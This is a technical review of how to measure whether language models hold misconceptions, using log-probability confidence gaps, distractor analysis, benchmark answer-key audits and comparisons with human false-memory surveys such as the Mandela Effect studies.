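| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
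| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Adding a second false rule accounted for three-quarters of the 43-point rise in pair accuracy but left the share almost unchanged. The model could not predict which false rule would apply, so it divided its probability among them. This made each wrong solution less probable relative to the correct one, without making the correct one more probable overall. Krestnikov first took the rise as evidence that training favours truth because true rules are easier to compress, but withdrew that claim after calculating the share.

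Very small models assign some probability to wrong answers absent from their training data, and a longer list of wrong answers includes more of that probability, so the fall in the share from 47.9% to 38.7% does not show a growing preference for false answers. A model of the same size trained without any false rule scored only 64.1% on a list of 18 strings, while one with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%. Krestnikov therefore concludes only that the share did not rise.

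The 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors preferred correct solutions. The correct solution's share was 59.0%, 9 points above chance. Pair accuracy was 87.4%, 37 points above chance, which made the preference look four times as strong. These models wrote correct solutions to only 52.8% of the test problems. When the errors instead followed a single coherent rule, the correct solution's share was 48.8%, which shows no preference for truth. Wrong solutions that followed the rule were slightly shorter, which accounts for much of the shortfall below 50%. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

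These results suggest that a distractor based on a consistent false rule is a much harder test than a random error. One exception was another single rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the correct solution with a 55.6% share. Krestnikov does not know which properties of a false rule make it a harder test.

Larger models showed the same conflict between the two measures. In one experiment, each wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, so a model could learn to predict it. Models with 474 million parameters assigned the correct solution 65.1% of the probability when it was compared with that wrong answer alone, but only 43.4% when the comparison included the other possible errors. A tester who used only the most relevant wrong answer would have seen a positive gap, even though the listed wrong answers together were more probable than the correct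 solution.

One remedy is a pooled gap, which subtracts the logarithm of the distractors' total probability from the log-probability of the correct answer. In the example with ten equally likely wrong solutions, the pooled gap is 0, as it should be when the model has no preference. Calculating a pooled gap requires a list of the main wrong answers, which is easy to make for generated mathematics but rarely possible for ordinary text. Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia paragraphs with a single replaced name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and even a model trained without false versions gave the correct paragraph only 5.6% of the total probability. For ordinary questions, a tester can pool a few strong distractors and also check what the model writes freely.

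### Scoring a distractor silently and showing it

With a cloze prompt, the tester scores each distractor separately, so the prompt doesn't include the distractors when the model rates the correct answer. Listing the answers in the prompt changes the task from recalling an answer to recognising one, which usually makes it easier.

Chhikara measured this effect in nine models on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered the questions once without options and once with a list containing the correct answer and distractors written by GPT-4o-mini. The models also stated their confidence in words. With the options listed, accuracy rose by up to 460% in relative terms, and calibration error fell by up to 90%.

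A gain of 460% multiplies accuracy by 5.6, so the model must have started below 18%. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that started at 5% could gain 400% without knowing anything. The improvement in calibration is also hard to interpret, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated whenever more of its answers are right, even if its confidence stays the same. The options also led models to change some correct answers to wrong ones, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, calibration error rose for the two largest models.

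Underwood and colleagues found a similar difference between recognising and producing answers. They asked reasoning models to choose between an answer the model itself had written badly and the authentic one, and the models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. A model may therefore have a positive gap when given both options but still write a wrong answer without them.

Some methods rely on how distractors affect a model that sees them. *CaliDist* adds distractors to the prompt, measures how much the model's predictions and uncertainty change, and adjusts its confidence accordingly. This reduced average calibration error from 23% to 7% on seven classification benchmarks. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* uses distractors that the model generates to correct its stated confidence. Neither method calculates a confidence gap.

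*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models gave up to 26% higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's, so a tester should put the correct answer and the distractor in the same place in the conversation. Silent scoring is better for finding out what a model would write unprompted. If users will give the model a list of options, the test should include the list.

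### When the answer key is wrong

An error in the answer key can make a model's correct answer look like a misconception. One MMLU question that Song and Park examined asks which biotic factor (one involving living things) could affect a population's growth. The key says "Destruction of the ozone layer", but the right answer is the option about a sudden loss of animal food. A model that favours the right answer gets a negative gap, which becomes more negative the more strongly the model favours it. Varying the wording won't reveal the error in the key, because a preference based on real knowledge is as stable across wordings as one based on a misconception.

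Ambiguous questions are also a problem. In a question from HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, a man stands in front of a running track and looks into the distance. According to the key, he then runs into a sand pit, but he could equally well raise his arms to the crowd, so a model that ranks the second continuation higher has only made a different guess.

An answer key may also depend on context that the prompt must supply. One question in *Chronologic* asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the viewpoint of a radio textbook published in 1924. The correct answer is "insufficient information", because this antenna did not exist until the 1940s. The wrong answers list real advantages, so a model would be right to choose one of them if the prompt left out the date.

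Even a small number of bad keys can account for many of the negative gaps. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 questions are flawed, the rate found in the expert review described below, and that a good model disagrees with the key on 20 of them. If the model also has negative gaps on 5% of the sound questions, or 49 of them, the flawed questions account for 29% of all its negative gaps. If it has negative gaps on only 1% of the sound questions, the flawed questions' share rises to two-thirds. The better the model, the larger the share of its negative gaps that will come from faults in the test. Apart from the rate of flawed questions, these figures are invented.

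### Auditing a benchmark with probabilities

Song and Park designed their audit to reduce the number of questions that people have to check. It works as follows:

1. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered them as lettered prompts, and the researchers converted the scores of the four letters into probabilities.
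2. For each question, they recorded the probability of the model's top choice and how evenly the rest was spread over the other options. The second number, normalised residual entropy, is 0 if a single option has all the remaining probability and 1 if the three share it equally. If they divide it 60:30:10, the value is 0.82.
3. They plotted each question as a point using these two numbers and calculated the average distance between points. A larger distance means that the benchmark contains a wider mixture of easy, hard and closely contested questions.
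4. They replaced all distractors with city names and ran the models again. The correct answer should now be obvious, so they flagged the questions that the models still got wrong.
5. People reviewed the flagged questions and decided whether the question or the replacement had caused the failure.

The second and third steps describe whole benchmarks and cannot identify individual bad questions. The average distance was 0.479 for MMLU and 0.404 for ARC, so the models' behaviour varied more on MMLU. But the evenness scores of individual questions were almost unrelated between models, with average rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.18 among the three.

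The faults turned up when city names were used as the wrong answers. This left 30 questions for review, of which 21 were false alarms. In 15 of these, the question asked for an exception, such as which option is not part of an atom, so a city name like Paris was also correct. In the other six, a city happened to fit, as Tokyo does for a question about where to eat blowfish. The remaining nine questions had possible faults, including three wrong keys and three ambiguous scenes. In one question about a die, a spreadsheet had turned the fractions into dates, so the correct answer of 1/6 read "6-Jan".

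Song and Park checked their method against MMLU-Redux, an expert review of MMLU that covered 373 of their questions and found nine flawed. The city-name test flagged two questions, both flawed, and missed the other seven. After they added a classifier based on GPT-4o-mini, the method flagged 11 questions, four of them flawed. Nine flaws are too few for precise estimates, but the method clearly misses many flaws.

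If a key wrongly gave Sydney as Australia's capital, replacing the other options with Paris, Seoul and Tokyo would make Sydney the most sensible choice, and the question would pass. A negative gap against the original distractors would reveal the error if the model had learned the correct capital. If several models favor the same answer over the key's, the key is more likely to be wrong, but this isn't proof, because models trained on similar text may have learned the same popular falsehood.

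Before blaming a model for a negative gap, a reviewer should do the following:

- Look up the answer in a reliable source that is independent of the benchmark.
- Check whether the distractor is also correct, perhaps for another date, place or reading of the question.
- Read the exact text that the model received, looking for damaged numbers, missing images and duplicate options.
- Ask whether someone who knows the subject could answer from that text alone.
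- Compare the length and style of the two answers, and check whether the gap changes sign under a different normalisation.

Reviewers should not know which answer the model preferred, since this could influence their judgement. They should also check a random sample of questions with positive gaps, because a model that makes the same error as the key gets a positive gap even though it is wrong. Correcting the key only where the model did badly would inflate its results.

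## Telling a misconception from missing knowledge

Even after a tester has ruled out a faulty answer key, a small or negative gap can have several causes. The model may have a misconception, lack the knowledge, or have learned the correct answer but fail to write it. The gap alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because it compares only two answers to one wording of one question.

### Equal gaps with different meanings

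The table below gives four invented profiles for a model that must name Australia's capital. To keep the arithmetic simple, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne share all of the probability. The last column is the log-probability of Sydney minus that of Melbourne.

| Invented profile | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Gap to strongest distractor | Sydney over Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +1.67 | +1.10 |
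| Flat | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| Split | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | +0.02 | +2.24 |
| Reversed | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.67 | +2.77 |

The clear profile suggests knowledge, and the reversed profile suggests a misconception. The flat and split profiles have almost the same gap, and a model with either one would answer "Canberra" if it always chose its most probable answer. But the flat profile looks like ignorance, since the model gives the three cities similar probabilities. In the split profile, the model gives Melbourne almost no probability and divides the rest almost evenly between the correct answer and one wrong answer.

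If the model sampled its answers at random, it would be wrong 64% of the time with the flat profile, and its errors would divide almost evenly between Sydney (53%) and Melbourne (47%). It would be wrong less often with the split profile, 52% of the time, but 90% of its errors would be Sydney. A developer who wants warning of a systematic error should worry more about the split profile, despite its lower error rate.

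The pooled gap, which compares Canberra with both distractors together, doesn't solve the problem. It is −0.58 for the flat profile and −0.08 for the split one, which makes the split profile look safer. A tester should therefore report the probability of every listed answer and any probability that falls outside the list. For a test with thousands of questions, the gap and the evenness score that Song and Park used in their audit would be a reasonable summary. The evenness score is almost exactly 1 for the flat profile and 0.46 for the split one.

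Averaging across wordings can also produce a misleading profile. If a model strongly favours Canberra under half the wordings and Sydney under the other half, its average profile will be split, even though its profile under each wording is not. The tester should look at each wording separately before averaging.

### Checking that the wrong answer is stable

The reversed profile is only a candidate misconception, because the preference for Sydney must persist to meet the definition. To check whether it does, the tester can vary the wording, the order of the options and the random sample.

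Repeated sampling is the weakest of these checks. If the model answers without reasoning first, about 80 of 100 samples from the reversed profile will be "Sydney", whatever the cause. These samples only re-estimate a probability that teacher forcing has already measured. Samples are more informative when the model reasons before answering, since each may reach its answer by a different route.

Changing the order of the options matters more for lettered prompts, because it exposes errors that come from a letter or a position. Rewording the question guards against errors that arise because one phrase happens to be common next to "Sydney" in the training text. The rewordings should differ in more than a word or two, and the tester should decide in advance how many of them must produce the same wrong answer.

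A model can pass all these checks by memorising a single false sentence. To see whether the error goes further, the tester has to ask questions whose answers follow from the same false belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) observes that earlier work had mostly checked consistency under paraphrase, and adds tests of whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it. It also checks whether logically unrelated statements are independent, as they should be. An invented set of questions about Australia shows how a tester might use both ideas.

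| Question | Correct answer | Answer implied by the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| In which city does the federal parliament sit? | Canberra | Sydney |
| Which state or territory contains the national capital? | Australian Capital Territory | New South Wales |
| Which Australian city hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics? | Melbourne | Melbourne |

The Olympics question is a control. If the model answers "Sydney" there too, it may favour the most famous Australian city in any question about Australia. The question about states is the most useful of the three, because a general preference for the word "Sydney" wouldn't produce the answer "New South Wales". If the model also names Istanbul and Toronto as capitals, it probably mistakes largest cities for capitals systematically, rather than holding a false belief only about Australia.

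A model may have a misconception even if its answers to related questions don't reflect it, because language models connect facts less reliably than people do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, cite work by Berglund and colleagues on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model could therefore consistently give the same wrong answer about the capital without carrying the error over to questions about the parliament. The tester would then have evidence of a narrow error and should describe it that way.

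### Certain answers that give way

Xu and colleagues show that a model's certainty on a single question can give way under misleading context. They collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples, which implies, with 95% confidence, that the model gives the correct answer to each at least 90% of the time. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model reliably names Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switches to Jacob Palis after other speakers in the prompt agree on Palis. The researchers call this interference mild, although a unanimous group arguably exerts strong pressure.

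They then tested whether related knowledge predicts which answers survive. For each of 2,000 facts, a language model wrote related questions, which the researchers screened and experts checked, leaving about eight per fact. The neighbour-consistency score combines the results:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for the m related questions. The exponent turns their product into a geometric mean, so a fact doesn't score lower merely because it has more related questions.

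The researchers kept only the facts that a model answered correctly every time, and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. Both groups started with at least 99% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy when the prompt included misleading remarks from simulated peers.

| Model | Low neighbour consistency | High neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
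| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

A difference of 10 to 12 points in all four models is good evidence that the score measures something that repeated sampling misses. But a high score is far from a guarantee that a correct answer will survive interference, since the high group still lost between a tenth and a fifth of its correct answers. The difference between the groups persisted in larger models, among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The same Qwen3 model lost far more accuracy in the first experiment than in this one, so the result of any such test depends heavily on the interference used.

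All of these experiments began with correct answers, so they show that knowledge can be brittle but don't directly test misconceptions. A tester could adapt the score by counting the answers that a misconception implies instead of the correct ones. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in 80% of samples and gives the implied wrong answers to three related questions in 70%, 60% and 60%. The score is 0.8 × 0.63, or about 0.51. If the last figure were 10%, the score would drop to 0.28, and if it were zero, the score would be zero. Because one badly chosen question can reduce the score to zero whatever the other results, the tester should also report the individual figures.

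The interference also needs adapting. If facts about Canberra in the prompt change the model's answer from Sydney to Canberra, the model may still have had a misconception, which the prompt corrected. True but irrelevant facts about Melbourne are a better test, because a model that switches from Sydney to Melbourne had no firm preference for Sydney.

### Counting where the wrong answers fall

If a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its wrong answers should be spread across the incorrect options, while a misconception should lead it to choose mostly the same one. But some clustering happens by chance, and people tend to underestimate how much.

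Suppose a tester asks a model for Australia's capital in six wordings, with Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane as the wrong options, and the model is wrong every time. If it picks one of the three cities at random each time, there are 3⁶ = 729 equally likely sequences of answers. Counting them gives the following chances.

| Wrong answers on the most popular distractor | Sequences | Probability |
|---|---|---|
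| 2 of 6 | 90 | 12.3% |
| 3 of 6 | 420 | 57.6% |
| 4 of 6 | 180 | 24.7% |
| 5 of 6 | 36 | 4.9% |
| 6 of 6 | 3 | 0.4% |

If the six answers are random, the most popular distractor receives an average of 3.23 of them, or 54%. A tester who expected a third would mistake this for a pattern. Five or more answers land on one distractor by chance about 5% of the time, so that result is fairly good evidence of a misconception on a single question. In a test of 100 such questions, though, about five would reach it by chance, so the tester would need a stricter threshold.

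Naming the suspected distractor in advance helps rule out chance. If six answers are picked at random from the three cities, the probability that at least five are Sydney is 13/729, or 1.8%, compared with 5.3% that at least five are the same city.

*FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test across models instead of wordings. Seventeen models each answered 10,198 multiple-choice questions in the style of two professional finance exams. The researchers then examined the hard questions, which most of the models got wrong, and excluded any that had lost a table or passage needed for the answer. On the 369 questions where they could calculate it, the median share of wrong answers on the most popular distractor was 0.923, compared with 0.605 expected by chance. The chance value is high because most of these questions had only two distractors. The share exceeded its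 chance value on 346 questions, and on 148 of them every wrong answer was the same.

That is far more agreement than random guessing would produce, but there are stronger alternative explanations than guessing. Lin and colleagues point out that exam writers design distractors around plausible mistakes, so the options could draw different models to the same error. The models also favored some answer positions. On the hard questions, they chose option A 27.5% of the time, though it was correct 35.2% of the time, and option C 34.1% of the time, though it was correct 25.0% of the time. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since models that are usually wrong must often choose a letter other than the correct one. The researchers left tests with reordered options to a later version.

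The calculation also assumes that the models choose independently, which is doubtful. Seven of the seventeen come from OpenAI, and models from one developer probably share much of their training data. In an extreme case, if six wrong answers came from two groups of three identical models, all six would agree by chance a third of the time, compared with 0.4% if the models were independent. The true dependence is surely weaker than that, but it would have to be measured before the reported concentration could be converted into a reliable probability.

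Because each model answered each question only once, the result can't show that any single model has a stable misconception. But the questions on which nearly all models choose the same wrong option may reveal misconceptions, so they are the ones to reword, reorder and follow up after rechecking the answer key. Whether people make the same errors is a separate question.

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), a set of visual puzzles for models that can process images, reports an apparently opposite result. Two of its tasks were recognising a rotated shape and predicting where the holes would appear in a folded and punched sheet of paper. In both, one of the three distractors closely resembled the correct answer. The researchers tested whether this distractor accounted for more than the one-third of wrong answers expected by chance.

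| Test-takers | Task | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Rotation | 0.44 |
| Models | Paper folding | 0.52 |
| People | Rotation | 0.073 |
| People | Paper folding | 0.014 |

The null result applies only to the models. People favoured the similar distractor in paper folding, and there was a hint of the same in rotation. The human figures rest on only about 30 wrong answers for each task, since 30 people each answered five questions per task and got about four in five right.

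The result for models is also less firm than the p-values suggest. A further analysis that accounted for repeated answers to the same question gave odds ratios of 1.17 for rotation and 1.09 for paper folding, where 1 means no preference. Given the standard errors, the similar distractor's true share of wrong answers could be as high as 50% in rotation and 43% in paper folding. The test also would not detect a preference for either of the other two distractors.

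Even so, the two studies are compatible. Most models in *Mind's Eye* scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on these tasks, and a model that guesses should spread its errors across the wrong options. In the finance exams, the best models answered about 85% of all questions correctly, so their errors on the hard ones were probably not guesses. A distractor written to catch a particular mistake can detect it only if the model can do enough of the task to make that mistake.

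### Errors made despite knowledge

A wrong answer, even a confident one, doesn't prove that a model holds a misconception or lacks the correct knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports that Simhi and colleagues documented cases in 2025 where models gave false answers with high certainty even though other tests showed that they had the correct knowledge. So a model that writes "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia hasn't necessarily learned that Sydney is the capital.

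For each question, Yeom and colleagues listed every accepted form of the correct answer, took the first token of each form, and added up the probabilities the model gave those tokens as it began its answer. They counted a wrong final answer as a "commitment failure" if this total was at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models (models trained further to follow instructions) on 3,000 short factual questions each.

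In one of their examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of its accepted forms had a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". The model instead chose "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, because its probability of 0.312 was higher than that of any single correct token. On these first tokens alone, a tester who listed only "Saint" would calculate a log-probability gap of −0.25, while one who added up the accepted forms would get +0.47. The error came from competition between wordings, which Holtzman and colleagues had described earlier, and is not evidence of a false belief.

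Commitment failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models. The table shows the smallest and largest model from each family. The last column includes only failures in which the model's first token matched no accepted form of the correct answer.

| Model | Commitment failures, share of all wrong answers | With a wrong first token, share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
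| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 10.2% |

The larger percentages overstate how often the models had learned the answer. About 80% of the failures began with a correct first token, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model had learned the correct answer, because all of that probability might come from "Adam Levine". The last column is the safer estimate because it avoids the clearest cases of this problem, though a token such as "St" can also begin many wrong answers.

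The threshold of 0.2 is also lenient. The flat profile at the start of this section gives Canberra 0.36, so any wrong answer sampled from it would count as an error despite knowledge, even though the model is close to guessing. To make a convincing case for knowledge, a tester would score all accepted forms of the complete correct answer, then check whether the model answers related questions correctly. If a model writes "Sydney" but places the parliament in Canberra and the capital in the Australian Capital Territory, a failure to produce the answer explains the error better than a misconception does.

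Yeom and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers with its failures that began with a wrong token. In both groups, the accepted first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. The most probable accepted token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. Some of this difference follows from how the failures were defined, because an accepted token that is less probable than a wrong one must have a probability below 0.5. In the larger instruction-tuned models, competition between wordings had mostly disappeared, and the failures occurred because one wrong token had become very probable.

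Instruction tuning seems to cause that rise. In failures with a wrong first token, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In versions without instruction tuning, it stayed at about 0.30 at every size. A gap of −1.67 in an instruction-tuned model may therefore exist partly because the tuning makes the model more confident in all its answers, right or wrong. A developer who has both versions could measure the gap in each to see how much of it was there before the tuning.

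## Checking the gap against human beliefs and errors

Even when a wrong answer survives rewording, the confidence gap may reflect something other than what the model has learned about the subject, such as a preference for common words. To validate the gap as a measure, a tester compares it with an independent record collected for another purpose. Records of human misconceptions are the obvious choice because language models learn from human writing and may pick up its errors.

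### What a validation study needs

The gap should agree with records of human beliefs and errors. Researchers often test this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the items are in the same order in two lists, −1 if they are in opposite orders and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of items than on the number of models. If the true correlation is 0.65, a tester needs about 130 items to estimate it to within 0.1.

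The gap should also be repeatable. Running the same text through the same model again gives the same probabilities, so a useful check is to compute each item's gap under two wordings and correlate the two sets of gaps. The square root of that correlation is roughly the highest correlation the gap can have with any other measure. If the two sets correlate at 0.6, that maximum is about 0.77.

Finally, the agreement should not come from word frequency, length or style. Many people misspell the title of the children's books *The Berenstain Bears* as "Berenstein". Surnames ending in "-stein" are far more common than surnames ending in "-stain", so a model may favour the misspelling even if it has never read it. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after removing the effect of such a factor:

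partial r = (r_gb − r_gf × r_bf) ÷ √[(1 − r_gf²)(1 − r_bf²)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that the gap correlates at 0.65 with how many people hold the false belief and at 0.7 with word frequency, and that these two correlate at 0.6 with each other. After controlling for word frequency, the correlation between the gap and human belief is 0.40, which could easily be chance with 13 items. The tester should control for how common the words are in general, not for how often the claim itself appears, since the claim's frequency may be exactly what the gap measures.

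### False memories and the Pythia models

The most direct attempt at such a validation is *Confidence Cartography*, a single-author study that Sanchez self-published in 2026 on Zenodo, an open repository. It covers seven models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built to study how language models change with size and training. Sanchez measured each model's teacher-forced confidence in the true and false versions of popular false memories, then correlated the ratio of the two confidences with the share of people who hold the false belief. The gap between the logarithms of the two confidences would give the same rank correlation, apart from its sign, because taking the logarithm of a ratio doesn't change the order of the items.

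The items are examples of the Mandela Effect, a false memory that many people share, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. The toolkit page for *Confidence Cartography* cites a YouGov survey as the source of the human figures. In YouGov's *Mandela Effect* (2022), 1,000 American adults answered nine such questions, choosing between a false version, a true version and "not sure". Six of the questions also offered "something else". The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

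| Topic | False version | Chose false | Chose true | False, among those who chose either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader's line | "Luke, I am your father" | 62% | 17% | 78% |
| Bear family in children's books | Berenstein | 61% | 20% | 75% |
| Monopoly mascot | has a monocle | 58% | 18% | 76% |
| Warner Bros. cartoons | Looney Toons | 57% | 36% | 61% |
| Fruit of the Loom logo | has a cornucopia | 55% | 21% | 72% |
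| Curious George | has a tail | 43% | 26% | 62% |
| Film about a genie | Shazam | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Stone Age cartoon | The Flinstones | 23% | 68% | 25% |
| Nelson Mandela | died in prison | 13% | 57% | 19% |

The survey supports only a rough rank correlation. Five of the nine false shares lie between 55% and 62%, and the margin of error is 3.3 points, so the order of those five is largely uncertain. Reversing it would lower a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.67. The human figure also depends on how the tester counts "not sure" answers. The last column compares two answers, as the gap does, so it is a closer match. Using that column moves Looney Toons from fourth place to sixth.

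YouGov notes that its questions didn't ask about memories directly, so some respondents may have guessed. Psychologists use a stricter test for shared false memories of images. According to Transparent Replications' summary, Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) required that people choose one specific wrong version, do so consistently and confidently, and make the error even when they are familiar with the image. A survey that checked these criteria would be better for comparison with a model's misconceptions.

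The wording of the items could also create agreement between the model's answers and human errors. For the monocle, the cornucopia and the tail, the false version is a positive statement and the true one is a negation. A model biased toward positive statements would seem to share these three human false beliefs.

Sentence length is another possible influence. The toolkit page lists mean confidence over all the tokens of a text as a summary figure. Suppose two versions of a sentence differ in one token, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and every other token has a probability of 0.5. The ratio of the means is 1.17 if the sentence has 4 tokens but 1.05 if it has 12. If Sanchez used ratios of this kind, an item's rank depends partly on the length of its sentence. The toolkit calls the mean `mean_top1_prob`, which would normally refer to the model's most probable token at each position, but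 the page describes the probability of the actual token. Anyone reusing the toolkit would need to check which one the code computes.

### Testing the reported correlations

Sanchez reports a correlation of ρ = 0.718 for the model with 1 billion parameters (p = 0.006) and ρ = 0.652 for each of the models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters (p = 0.016). Each correlation is based on 13 items. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relation. A rough 95% interval for 0.652 runs from 0.16 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

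The toolkit page repeats the correlation of 0.652 and its p-value but gives the number of items as nine. With nine items, that correlation would have a p-value of about 0.06, not the one reported. Nine items also can't produce 0.652 without ties, since the nearest possible values are 0.650 and 0.667, and no two of YouGov's false shares are equal. With 13 items and one tied pair in either list, 0.652 and 0.718 are both possible, and both match their reported p-values. The published result was therefore almost certainly based on 13 items. But YouGov published only nine such questions, so at least four of the human figures must come from somewhere else, and anyone replicating the result would need to know where.

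The results from the seven models are not independent. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so they probably share many preferences, and all seven results depend on the same few human figures. If one item's wording happens to favour the false version, it may do so in every model. Running seven tests also makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises the lowest to 0.04 and the other two to 0.11. This correction still assumes that Sanchez did not try several ways of scoring the items.

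Results from other model families would be better evidence, and results on new items would be better still. The documentation for a later toolkit, *rho-eval v2.2* (Sanchez, 2026), reports false-memory correlations of 0.829 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.771 for Mistral-7B and 0.257 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. These are based on only six items, so a correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. The two larger values are encouraging, but none of the three confirms the original finding.

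### Medical myths, model size and early training

Sanchez also tested medical misconceptions and reports 88% accuracy for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with p = 0.01. The toolkit page describes 25 pairs of claims, so 88% would mean the model preferred the true version in 22 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 97%.

The reported p-value doesn't fit a comparison with coin flips. The probability of getting at least 22 of 25 right by guessing is about 0.00008, or 0.00016 for a two-sided test. A different number of pairs doesn't resolve the mismatch either. The smallest sets that can give 88% are 7 of 8, with a one-sided p-value of 0.035, and 14 of 16, with 0.002. The test may have used 100 random shuffles, which would make the smallest possible p-value about 0.01. The count of 25 is plausible but less well supported than the count of 13. If there were 25 pairs, the result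 is stronger evidence against guessing than the paper claims, though it still depends on how Sanchez selected and worded them.

On a separate truth-detection benchmark, accuracy rose steadily with size, from 71% in the smallest model to 92% in the largest. But the correlation with human false beliefs was the same at 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and higher at 1 billion. Larger models seem better at favouring true statements but no more like people in their errors, although 13 items are too few to rule out a modest trend in the correlation.

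Sanchez reports that the signal appeared by training step 256. According to *Pythia*, an online guide to the models' saved checkpoints, each step covers about 2.1 million tokens and full training takes 143,000 steps. The model had therefore seen about 537 million tokens by step 256, or 0.18% of the total. By then it had probably learned common words and short phrases but few facts. If the ranking of the items was already in place, word frequency is a serious rival explanation. The signal's early appearance also doesn't show that early gaps forecast later errors.

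### Spread or truth

Sanchez's reading that confidence tracks how easily a belief spreads rather than whether it is true fits how these models learn. Pythia models learn only to predict text, so if writers usually misquote Darth Vader as saying "Luke, I am your father", a good predictor should give that wording a high probability. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating how text is distributed from predicting a response, and notes that the two goals often conflict. A model can assign high probability to a misquotation as text and still give the correct line when a user asks for it. A result from Pythia therefore needs to be retested before anyone applies it to a model trained to answer questions.

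Widely repeated claims are often true, so it is hard to tell whether a model's confidence follows how common a claim is or whether it is true. The medical result could reflect either, since accurate medical claims may have been more common in the training text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on open-ended questions when the researchers sampled answers and assessed confidence in their meaning. So popularity may be a good guide to truth on average but still fail on questions that most people get wrong.

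A survey measures what people believe, which is only indirect evidence of what the training text contains. Pythia allows a more direct test because its training text, the Pile, is public. A tester could count how often the true and false versions of each claim occur there and see whether those counts predict the gaps better than which version is true. The most informative items would be claims whose true version is rarer than the false one. EleutherAI also trained each model size on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. If repetition causes the gap, the models trained on that version should be less confident in claims that lost many copies.

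If Sanchez is right, a small or negative gap is a useful warning about common myths, which many users will ask about. But it would also raise false alarms over obscure truths and miss errors on topics where the training text contains no popular falsehood.

### The rho-eval toolkit

Sanchez later extended the method into rho-eval, a software package for auditing language models. The documentation for the first version, *rho-eval* (Sanchez, 2026), lists 806 test items on five behaviours, including factual accuracy, bias and sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong). *rho-eval v2.6.0* (Sanchez, 2026) lists 1,826 items on eight behaviours and describes all the scores as rank correlations over teacher-forced confidence.

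That description doesn't fit the sample report in the first version's documentation, where the values of ρ are pass rates. They are 0.773 for bias (232 of 300 items), 0.120 for sycophancy (18 of 150) and 0.420 for reasoning (42 of 100). A pass rate of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 mean quite different things, so users should not average the scores or compare them across behaviours, although the report itself gives an average.

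The factual scores include real correlations, but some are calculated from very few items. The documentation for *rho-eval v2.2* reports results for Qwen2.5-0.5B after compression that discards the less important parts of some weight matrices. The table shows the correlations at each compression level, where 100% means no compression.

| Share kept | False memories (6 items) | Medical myths (5 items) |
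|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.257 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.371 | 0.100 |
| 80% | 0.257 | 0.600 |
| 70% | 0.771 | 0.100 |
| 60% | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.714 | 0.700 |

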